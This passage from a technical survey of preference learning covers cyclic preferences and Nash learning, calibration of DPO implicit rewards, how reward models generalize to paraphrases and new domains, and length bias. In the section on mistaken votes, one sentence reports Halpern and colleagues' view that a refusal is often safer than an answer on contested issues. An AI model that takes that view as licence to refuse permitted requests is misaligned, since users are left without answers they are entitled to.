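Swapping the responses changes the sign of the argument of $\sigma$, so the two probabilities add up to one. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the probability becomes $\sigma(a_1 - a_2)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with $a$ as the reward. Cycles become possible when $b$ varies. If $(a, b)$ is (0.89, 0) for A, (−0.45, 0.77) for B and (−0.45, −0.77) for C, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of about two thirds, as in the Condorcet case.

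A policy can't just maximize such preferences, because in a cycle every response loses to some other one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing on its own. With the three annotators and no KL penalty, the equilibrium is to write each of A, B and C a third of the time. A policy that always writes A loses to C two thirds of the time, while the even mixture wins half of its comparisons against any opponent.

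Ideal DPO training would instead keep the reference model's proportions, so if that model writes A 90% of the time, the trained policy would too.

These methods have done well in tests. Munos and colleagues demonstrated theirs on summarization. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2024), Wu, Sun and colleagues used a related method and a small pairwise preference model to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The trained model reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, and did better on MT-Bench than a model trained with repeated rounds of DPO. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that its model was more accurate than Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench.

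The gains probably don't come from handling cycles. Each RewardBench test case compares one chosen response with one rejected response, so a model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every case right. The general model's advantage on this benchmark must come from something else, such as the extra numbers making it easier to train. Wu and colleagues also changed the loss function, and a different loss can improve a policy even when all preferences are transitive.

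The main argument against these methods is that cycles may be too rare to matter. In TASTE, cycles reduce a single score's accuracy by about 2 points, while Zhu and colleagues' best model was at least 9 points below the ceiling. Training a single-score model better could therefore improve accuracy far more than modeling cycles would. But TASTE covers only images and ten designers, and cycles could be more common among people with more varied tastes or on prompts that require harder trade-offs.

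A general preference model also does not solve the other problems with pooled labels. The college example has only two responses and no cycle, but without a KL penalty the Nash policy would always give the response the majority prefers, which leaves out the grant.

Developers can check whether cycles matter for their own data before changing methods. They would need to collect a third response and labels for all three pairs on a few hundred prompts, and ask annotators some of the questions twice. With 300 prompts and a cycle rate near 16%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If each annotator labels all three pairs for a prompt, a cycle rate clearly above half the share of repeated questions whose answers changed would suggest that random error is not the only cause.

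## Are the predicted preference probabilities right?

High accuracy doesn't show that the predicted probabilities are right. Multiplying every reward margin by ten changes the probabilities but leaves the accuracy the same. For example, a margin of 0.85 predicts that 70% of annotators prefer the chosen response, and raising it to 8.5 changes that prediction to 99.98%.

Suppose 70% of annotators really do prefer response A. A model that predicts 70% and a model that predicts 99% both rank A first, so each matches 70% of individual labels. Two other scores, log loss and the Brier score, separate the models (lower is better for both):

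| Predicted share for A | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The overconfident model scores worse than one that predicts 50% for everything, even though it is more accurate. The ordinary DPO loss is the log loss of the policy's predictions, so a rising validation loss with steady accuracy is a sign of overconfidence.

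### Log loss, Brier score and calibration error

The log loss of a prediction is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability $p$ that the first response wins and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers the first response, the expected Brier score is

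$$\alpha(1-p)^2 + (1-\alpha)p^2 = (p-\alpha)^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

The model can reduce only the first term, which is zero when $p=\alpha$. The second term comes from disagreement among annotators. Log loss is also lowest at $p=\alpha$. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper because only the true share gives the best expected score.

Both scores depend on how predictable the annotators are as well as on whether the probabilities fit. Expected calibration error (ECE) looks only at the fit. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction $c_k$ in each bin with the observed frequency $f_k$. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs $n_k$ in each bin:

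$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k - c_k|$$

In this example with 1,000 pairs, confidence is the probability that the model gives to the response it ranks higher:

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Ranked correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 400 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 300 | 97% | 80% | 17 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 17, or 10.1 percentage points. The model's average confidence of 77.1% is also 10.1 points above its accuracy of 67%.

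A calibrated model has no such difference. Among the pairs with confidence $c$, it is right in a share $c$ of cases, so averaging over all pairs gives

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big] = \text{average confidence}$$

Developers can therefore detect overall overconfidence by comparing two averages. If a library logs rewards without $\beta$, they have to multiply the rewards by $\beta$ first. Matching averages don't prove that the individual probabilities are right, because a model can be too confident on some pairs and not confident enough on others.

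Shen and colleagues point out that ECE is misleading on preference data if $p$ is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The outcome is then always 1, so a well-calibrated prediction of 70% looks 30 points too low. They instead enter every pair twice, once in each order, with outcomes of 1 and 0, which gives the same result as the confidence bins in the table.

A low ECE can also be uninformative. If every pair is entered in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. A model that predicts 70% for a group of pairs also has an ECE of zero if the true preference rate is 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half, even though every prediction is 20 points off. In small samples, the ECE is too high because chance gaps in different bins don't cancel. With 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of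 about 3 points.

### Vote shares and majority labels

If several people have judged each pair, developers can compare each prediction with the share of votes, which exposes errors that average out within a bin. Replacing the votes with the majority's choice changes what the model should predict. If 70% of the population prefers a response, that response wins a vote of five annotators 84% of the time, so a model calibrated to such votes should predict 84%. With a very large panel it should predict nearly 100%, and 70%, the correct forecast of one annotator's choice, would look badly underconfident.

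Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* how this can mislead developers. They studied image and text classifiers, not reward models, and adjusted them by temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. They chose the $T$ that gave the lowest log loss on held-out labels. Confidence falls when $T$ is above 1 and rises when it is below 1.

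Their first test used artificial data with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, annotators chose one class 70% of the time and another 30%, but the majority label was always the first class. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave $T=0.62$, which made the classifier more confident. Its ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while its ECE against individual annotators' labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A developer with only the majority labels would have thought calibration had improved.

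They also used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how the meanings of two sentences are related. For one classifier, RoBERTa-Large, the results were:

| Labels used to choose $T$ | ECE against individual annotators |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.8% |
| Majority label | 10.6% |
| All votes | 3.2% |
| One random vote per example | 2.8% |

Using one random vote per example worked as well as using all 100. A single vote gives little information about its own example, but the average log loss on random votes is an unbiased estimate of the loss against the full vote shares. A preference dataset can therefore be good enough for calibration if it has one randomly chosen annotator per pair, but not if it has only majority verdicts.

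Vote shares from small panels are noisy too. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that this noise adds a constant to the expected squared error. With $n$ annotators per pair, the constant is the average of $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n$ over all pairs, where $\alpha$ is the share of the population that prefers a given response. If that share is 70% and four people judge the pair, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.0525. The constant is the same for every model, so it makes them all look worse than they are by the same amount.

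### What rescaling can and can't repair

Dividing implicit reward margins by $T$ is the same as calculating them with $\beta/T$ instead of $\beta$. This doesn't change the policy, so whether the policy counts as overconfident depends on the $\beta$ used to calculate the margins.

Overconfidence can still be harmful. Suppose developers train a policy with $\beta=0.1$ and find that its predictions fit only after they halve the margins. Halving the margins corrects the predictions but doesn't change the policy, which is optimal for the corrected rewards at $\beta=0.05$. The policy has therefore moved away from the reference model as if the KL penalty had been half as strong as the developers intended.

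Developers who use an explicit reward model can rescale its rewards before reinforcement learning begins, which changes the resulting policy, but with DPO they would have to train the policy again.

### Why one label per pair makes margins grow

For both DPO and explicit reward models, the loss on a pair with only one label keeps falling as the margin grows. The pair's weight in training drops to 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, but never reaches zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that the scores of explicit Bradley–Terry models have no upper or lower bound.

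A model learns sensible probabilities by treating similar pairs alike. For example, ten training pairs might each offer a brief answer and a detailed one, with annotators preferring the brief answer in seven. If the model treats the pairs alike, the margin that minimizes its loss is 0.85 in favour of the brief answer, which gives the correct probability of 70%. A model that can tell the pairs apart can lower its loss further by memorizing each label. Its margins then grow in favour of the brief answer on seven pairs and the detailed one on three. Training accuracy reaches 100%, although new annotators would still split about 70/30.

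Label smoothing limits this growth by treating every label as if it had a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the margin stops at 2.2 and the prediction at 90%.

IPO, the variant of DPO with a finite target, instead penalizes the squared distance between the target $1/(2\tau)$ and $h$, the amount by which training has shifted the log-ratio towards the chosen response. If a share $\alpha$ of many labels favours that response, the best value is

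$$h = \frac{2\alpha-1}{2\tau}$$

The table compares the ideal results for a single label and for many labels on the same pair:

| Method | One label | Many labels, 70% for the same response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Margin grows without limit | Margin 0.85, prediction 70% |
| DPO with 10% smoothing | Margin 2.2, prediction 90% | Margin 0.66, prediction 66% |
| IPO, $\tau=0.1$ | Shift of 5 nats | Shift of 2 nats |

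Smoothing makes the last prediction slightly too low because it adds artificial disagreement to labels that already disagree. It adds the same amount to every pair, whether people are unanimous or evenly split.

Converting an IPO shift into a probability takes a different formula than for DPO. Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}+\tau h$, so with $\tau = 0.1$ a shift of 2 nats means 70%. The DPO conversion, which multiplies the shift by a $\beta$ of 0.1 and applies the logistic function, gives 55%. Comparing the calibration of DPO and IPO with the same formula is therefore misleading. Even with the correct formula, no loss function can recover a pair's vote share from one vote. IPO keeps the shift finite, but a single label still drives it to 5 nats, which converts to 100%.

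Early stopping keeps the same training target but ends training before the margins reach it. It works only if developers choose the checkpoint using a measure that penalizes overconfidence, such as validation log loss. Accuracy is unsuitable because it can stay level or even improve while the predicted probabilities get worse.

### Why flipped labels lowered calibration error

A reward model can become less confident without losing much accuracy. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, their explicit reward models kept most of their accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. With the UltraFeedback dataset, the expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped.

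Flipping 30% of labels has the same average effect on the loss as smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.3$. A unanimous preference becomes a 70% preference, so the ideal margin drops from infinity to 0.85. The original models were probably overconfident on RewardBench, and the added noise happened to offset some of that.

This isn't a reason to prefer noisy data, because as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, all predictions approach 50% too, and calibration error can fall to zero even though the model has learned nothing. Temperature scaling can lower confidence without flipping any labels. The experiment is more useful for comparing datasets. Probabilities collapsed fastest for Anthropic's data and for a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, which Shen and colleagues take as a hint that Anthropic's labels were already noisier.

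### Direct measurements for DPO

*RewardUQ* (2026) measured the calibration of implicit rewards directly. It compared four methods of estimating how uncertain a reward is, three using explicit reward models and one using DPO. For the DPO method, the researchers trained Qwen 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters while randomly switching off units just before the output layer. They then averaged the implicit rewards over 20 random patterns of switched-off units. After training on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.10 on RewardBench. In the smallest models, most predictions were close to 50%, and the more confident ones were slightly too confident.

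These are good results for DPO, but the researchers tried several training settings and favored those with an ECE below 0.05 on validation data. Of the DPO $\beta$ values they tried (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), they chose 0.01 for every model. At that value, a prediction of 70% requires a log-ratio shift of 85 nats, compared with 8.5 nats at the common setting of 0.1. An ordinary DPO run, with a higher $\beta$ and no averaging, may be calibrated quite differently. RewardBench also has one curated answer per pair, so the result doesn't show whether the predictions match vote shares when people disagree.

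Calibration looks worse in the translation experiment described earlier, where a policy trained with DPO on clear pairs alone gave probabilities near 0 or 1 for most tied pairs. The two results are compatible, because that policy was trained only on the best and worst of 32 translations, which included no close calls, whereas UltraFeedback contains many. The choice of training pairs may therefore matter as much for calibration as the choice between implicit and explicit rewards.

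### Models that predict a distribution

Some developers replace the single reward with a distribution. The explicit reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. If response A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, and response B is certain to get a 6, A wins with probability 60%.

On RewardBench, the expected calibration error of a 32-billion-parameter language model was 26.7% before preference training, 10.6% after it, and 5.2% after training that also used labels grading responses as bad, normal or good. But these figures measure calibration on the three grades, not on pairwise choices, so the last model had trained on the same kind of label that the test used. It ranked pairs slightly less accurately than the model trained without the grades, at 88.9% compared with 91.3%.

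Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language model judges to state the share of people who would prefer a response. Such judges compare two responses directly and have neither an implicit nor an explicit reward. The researchers tested them on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | ECE | Squared error against vote share | Agreement with majority |
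|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | 0.129 | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Supervised training, 5,000 pairs with ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 50,000 pairs with one vote each | 0.088 | 0.076 | 87.1% |

Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, but reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score came closer to the vote shares of individual pairs. Temperature scaling applies the same adjustment to every pair, so it can correct average confidence without improving the model's ability to distinguish contentious pairs from clear ones. With a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning also had a lower ECE than temperature scaling (0.102 against 0.153).

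Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, collecting one vote on many pairs is better than collecting ten votes on a few. This agrees with the ChaosNLI result, but Li and colleagues changed the training method along with the data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra pairs. The votes also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. On a separate test with human labels, the judges agreed well with the majority of three people, but Li and colleagues report no calibration results for that test.

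### Calibration for individual annotators

People who rank responses in the same order can still differ in how consistently they choose. For the same pair, one person might pick the better response 90% of the time and another only 60%. A shared reward model can rank every pair correctly for both people, but it predicts a single probability for each pair, which can't match both rates.

Raj's personal slopes and offsets for an explicit reward model lowered the log loss on held-out preference pairs by 5.7% but left accuracy unchanged.

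The median change per pair was close to zero, and a minority of people accounted for most of the improvement. The slopes must have produced the change in log loss, because a person's offset (how much higher or lower they rate everything than others do) cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Raj instead attributes the improvement to people with unusual offsets.

### Can several rewards match a divided vote?

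Halpern and colleagues instead train several explicit reward models. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of models that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Developers can then train a separate policy on each reward model, offer users several answers, or pick a policy at random for each request.

A fairly small group of models is enough in principle. If every annotator's choices follow a consistent order and each of $k$ models copies the order of a random annotator, the expected squared error on a pair is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

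The experiments tested the method with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, three with human votes and one with votes derived from other models' scores. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that votes the same way every time. On a pair with a 70% majority, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09, because it can only predict 0% or 100%. This baseline is strong in one respect, because it is assumed to always pick the majority side. But the error limit doesn't apply to a single Bradley–Terry reward read as a probability, which could predict 70% exactly. The group still has the advantage that it can produce different policies, since a single reward leads to only one policy however well calibrated it is.

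### Predicting mistaken votes correctly

Annotators often can't check every claim in a response. Suppose 80% of them prefer a fluent answer with the wrong date to a clumsy answer with the right date. A model that predicts 80% is perfectly calibrated on this pair. At $\beta=0.1$, ideal DPO training would multiply the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

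No calibration measure would detect this, because they all compare the predictions with the same votes. The votes may also not come from the people whose preferences we want to predict. In Li and colleagues' data, Gemini simulated people's votes, so a judge that matched the data perfectly would have learned to predict Gemini's simulation.

Even accurate votes don't always show what a model should do. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that reflects the population's views. To find out whether annotators rewarded errors, developers need a second set of labels from people with the time and expertise to check the responses.

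## Does accuracy carry over to new wording and new tasks?

Accuracy carries over only partly. Both implicit and explicit reward models usually become less accurate when the test pairs come from a different source than the training pairs. Implicit reward models tend to do worse than explicit ones on unfamiliar wording, but they did better in some tests on mathematics and code. For a fair comparison, researchers train both from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so that the main difference is how the model computes the reward.

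### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They used three training sets: Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena votes and UltraFeedback. They then tested each model on new pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. These are the averages over the nine combinations of language model and training set:

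| Reward model | Own dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

Both the implicit and explicit models lost more than 10 points of accuracy when moved to another dataset, while the difference between them was only about 3 points. That difference was consistent, though, with the explicit model more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons on other datasets, against 52% on its own dataset.

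Part of the 10-point fall may come from the labels, because some datasets have a lower accuracy ceiling than others. But the labels can't explain the gap between the two kinds of model, because they were the same for both. Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Llama 3 8B. The implicit model did worse in both cases.

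In some tests, though, the implicit version of Gemma 2B was more accurate than the explicit one. After training on Chatbot Arena votes, it was about 1 point more accurate on UltraFeedback and scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 62.0% for the explicit version.

### Why particular words matter

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in how rewards change during training. A language model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. To simplify the mathematics, the researchers assumed that training leaves these representations fixed and changes only the final layer.

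Suppose an explicit reward model takes one training step on a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. The reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is a hidden representation, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's weight in training. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in the same direction. The reward rises if the new response's representation resembles that of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, and the response's wording affects the reward only through this representation.

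The change in an implicit reward also depends on the words themselves. It is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in one of the training responses. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. If the training token is $a$ and the new token is $b$, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(b) - q(a) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. Terms from the chosen response count positively and terms from the rejected response count negatively.

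Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and a third word 0.1 in both contexts. The sum at the end is then 0.42. If the chosen response contains "yes", the coefficient is 0.42 for a new response with "yes" but −0.48 for one with "certainly". Making "yes" more likely therefore makes "certainly" less likely, even though they mean the same thing, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Similarly, training that lowers the probability of "no" can raise that of "nope".

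### The unseen-token theorem

Razin and colleagues prove that in an extreme case the implicit reward learns nothing about new words. The theorem assumes that:

- the hidden representations stay fixed;
- every training response is a single token;
- both kinds of model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the reference model is the starting point.

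Both models then reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On test pairs whose two tokens never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit model can do much better. With enough training, it correctly ranks at least the test pairs that are correctly ranked by the max-margin separator, the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training representations by the widest margin.

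Each token has its own row of weights in the final layer, and its score is the inner product of that row with the prompt's representation. Training on "yes" and "no" changes only their two rows, so the scores of "certainly" and "nope" stay the same. Their probabilities change by the same factor when the model rescales all probabilities to add up to one. This proves that their implicit rewards are always tied, and a tie counts as half a point.

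Real training doesn't meet these assumptions. It changes the representations too, and long responses consist mostly of common tokens that appear in the training data. The theorem shows how an implicit reward can fail on new wording, but not how often it does.

### Agreement in different words

Razin and colleagues next tested the idea with full sentences. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Every chosen response expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and every rejected one expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small language models on 80 prompts and tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases:

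| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit reward models stayed accurate on new prompts but reversed almost every ranking when the wording changed. The explicit models' success also fits the theory, since for the instruction-tuned models, the max-margin separator ranked every paraphrased pair correctly before any training.

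An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, and the choice of paraphrases may be part of the reason. Both agreeing paraphrases began with "My response would be". In the training data, "My" was the first word of half the rejected responses and none of the chosen ones. DPO would have made "My" a less likely opening and so lowered the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. This supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a result closer to 50%.

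### Paraphrases, translations and changes of domain

The most realistic tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to math problems. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

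The table shows average accuracy over the six models and three runs of each:

| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on math | Implicit, trained on math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
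| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench, math | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on chat, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit models on every version of UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. The drops in accuracy support this less than the rankings do. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit models, and translation into French lowered it by 10.7 and 3.0 points respectively. The implicit models were already 10.6 points behind on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, because even ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses.

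The clearest evidence comes from models trained on RewardMATH. Explicit and implicit reward models both scored about 97% on new pairs from that dataset, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better. After training on chat, they led by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and by 8 points on code, and they were level on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, they led by 14 points on code, but both kinds of model scored at or below 50% on chat, no better than guessing. Razin and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why implicit rewards did better on code.

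Each test set had only about 200 pairs, so the standard error from the choice of pairs is about 3 points. Gaps as small as the one in French are therefore uncertain, but the larger gaps are much too big to be due to chance.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the chat results. An implicit reward uses every token's representation, while an explicit model normally uses only the last one. But explicit models that averaged over all tokens behaved like ordinary explicit models. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward also made little difference.

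These results don't fully agree with those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on a model's own dataset. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the explicit version of Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback also beat the implicit one on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, by 83.0% to 71.7%. The amount of training may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained once or twice on far more pairs, while Razin and colleagues went through 2,000 pairs five times, until the models ranked more than 99% of them correctly. A model that has memorized a small dataset has seen fewer ways of wording a good answer. Repeating the comparison with different amounts of data would test this explanation.

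### Recognizing answers without being able to write them

Some researchers had suggested instead that implicit rewards generalize worse because DPO trains one model both to score responses and to write them. Writing a correct answer is often harder than recognizing one, and if an implicit reward model had to learn to write correct answers first, it would score responses less accurately.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy because each step only has to follow an existing connection, but finding a route can require a very long search. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points each. The chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that wasn't.

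On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The researchers then sampled one answer from the DPO policy for each of the 1,200 networks, and none of the answers was a valid cycle.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. Razin and colleagues prove that every correct answer's implicit reward can be at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect answer's, even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Accuracy requires only that $\delta$ is above zero. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the experiment, a margin of 0.01 is possible even if that total probability grows by no more than a factor of about 2.7.

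Ten points can be connected in 181,440 different round trips, ignoring starting point and direction. Suppose only one of these is a Hamiltonian cycle in a given network, the reference model picks among them at random, and training makes the correct one 2.7 times as likely. The implicit reward would be 100% accurate, but the policy would produce an average of about 0.02 correct answers in 1,200 attempts.

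The experiment shows that a model's implicit reward can recognize good answers even if the model hasn't learned to generate them, so accuracy doesn't measure how well the model generates answers. A developer who saw 99.3% accuracy in a training log might conclude that the model had learned to find Hamiltonian cycles, when it couldn't find any.

Even the ability to recognize correct orderings may be limited. A network in this experiment had about 17 of the 45 possible connections. If the rejected orderings were random, about six of their ten steps would have been between unconnected points, so a rough count of the missing connections would be enough to rank each pair. Accuracy might be lower if the rejected orderings had only one wrong step.

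### The same responses under different prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adapts to what the user asked for. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks. For each response, they wrote a prompt that made it the best of the four. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery is best for a lawyer preparing a document, while a chatty explanation is best for someone speaking to teenagers.

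This design keeps many shortcuts from beating chance. Each response is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A rule that ignores the prompt, such as always choosing the longest response, therefore scores exactly 50% on pairs and picks the right answer from all four responses 25% of the time.

| Scoring method | Correct pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ranking that ignores the prompt | 50.0% | 25.0% |
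| Tülu 3 8B DPO (implicit reward) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B RM (explicit reward model) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, own log-probabilities | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (explicit reward model) | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The two Tülu models have the same underlying language model, and Zhou and Li take the 7-point gap as evidence that explicit reward models are better evaluators. But the models were trained separately, and differences in their preference data and settings could account for some of the gap, so this is weaker evidence than the matched comparisons of Razin and colleagues. Explicit reward models didn't always do well either, as RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.0%.

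Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The benchmark's two DPO models, Tülu and Zephyr, ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings in 56% to 59% of cases, about as often as the Skywork model did. Unstable rankings therefore don't explain their low accuracy. The two models seem to rank some responses highly regardless of the prompt's content.

Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the benchmark varies only style. It doesn't show how well the tested models would predict real users' choices.

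### Response length as a shortcut

A reward model can score well on familiar data by learning a feature that merely tends to accompany good responses. The best-known example is length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much explicit reward models relied on it. They changed the training data so that longer responses were no more likely to be the chosen ones, and trained the models again:

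| Training data | WebGPT (web questions) | Stack Exchange (technical questions) | RLCD (synthetic dialogues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the model was barely better than chance when it couldn't rely on length. The original model's rewards had a correlation of 0.72 with response length, even though the dataset favoured longer responses only slightly. Another change to training halved this correlation while accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%, so a model doesn't need such a strong length bias to be this accurate.

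Implicit rewards also depend on length because they sum changes in log-probability over all tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a typical answer by 0.01 nats, a 300-token response gains 3 nats and a 100-token response gains 1. If training makes typical tokens less likely, as in likelihood displacement, the longer response loses more, so the bias can favor either longer or shorter responses.

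In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that the chosen responses in Anthropic's data averaged 79.6 tokens, only slightly more than the 75.7 for rejected ones. To counter the longer answers that DPO models write, they added $\alpha$ times the difference in length to the margin in the DPO loss, with $\alpha = 0.01$ for this dataset. A chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one therefore adds 0.5 to the margin, and the policy learns less from the pair.

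The length bonus changes what implicit reward accuracy measures. If the implicit reward margin on such a pair is −0.2, the usual formula counts the pair as wrong. Adding the length bonus raises the margin to 0.3, so the model correctly predicts the annotator's choice. A developer who compares this policy with an ordinary DPO policy needs to say which margin the accuracy uses.

Keeping the chosen response likely may also make accuracy carry over less well to new data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several DPO variants on UltraFeedback and on two datasets they hadn't been trained on, using a reward divided by length. It reports that accuracy fell more on the new datasets for DPO+SFT and DPOP, which are designed to keep the chosen response likely, than for the other methods.

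### Is length always a false cue?

People may prefer longer responses for good reasons. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations tend to be longer and that users sometimes ask for detail. A reward model that ignored length completely could therefore be less accurate because it missed some of these legitimate preferences.

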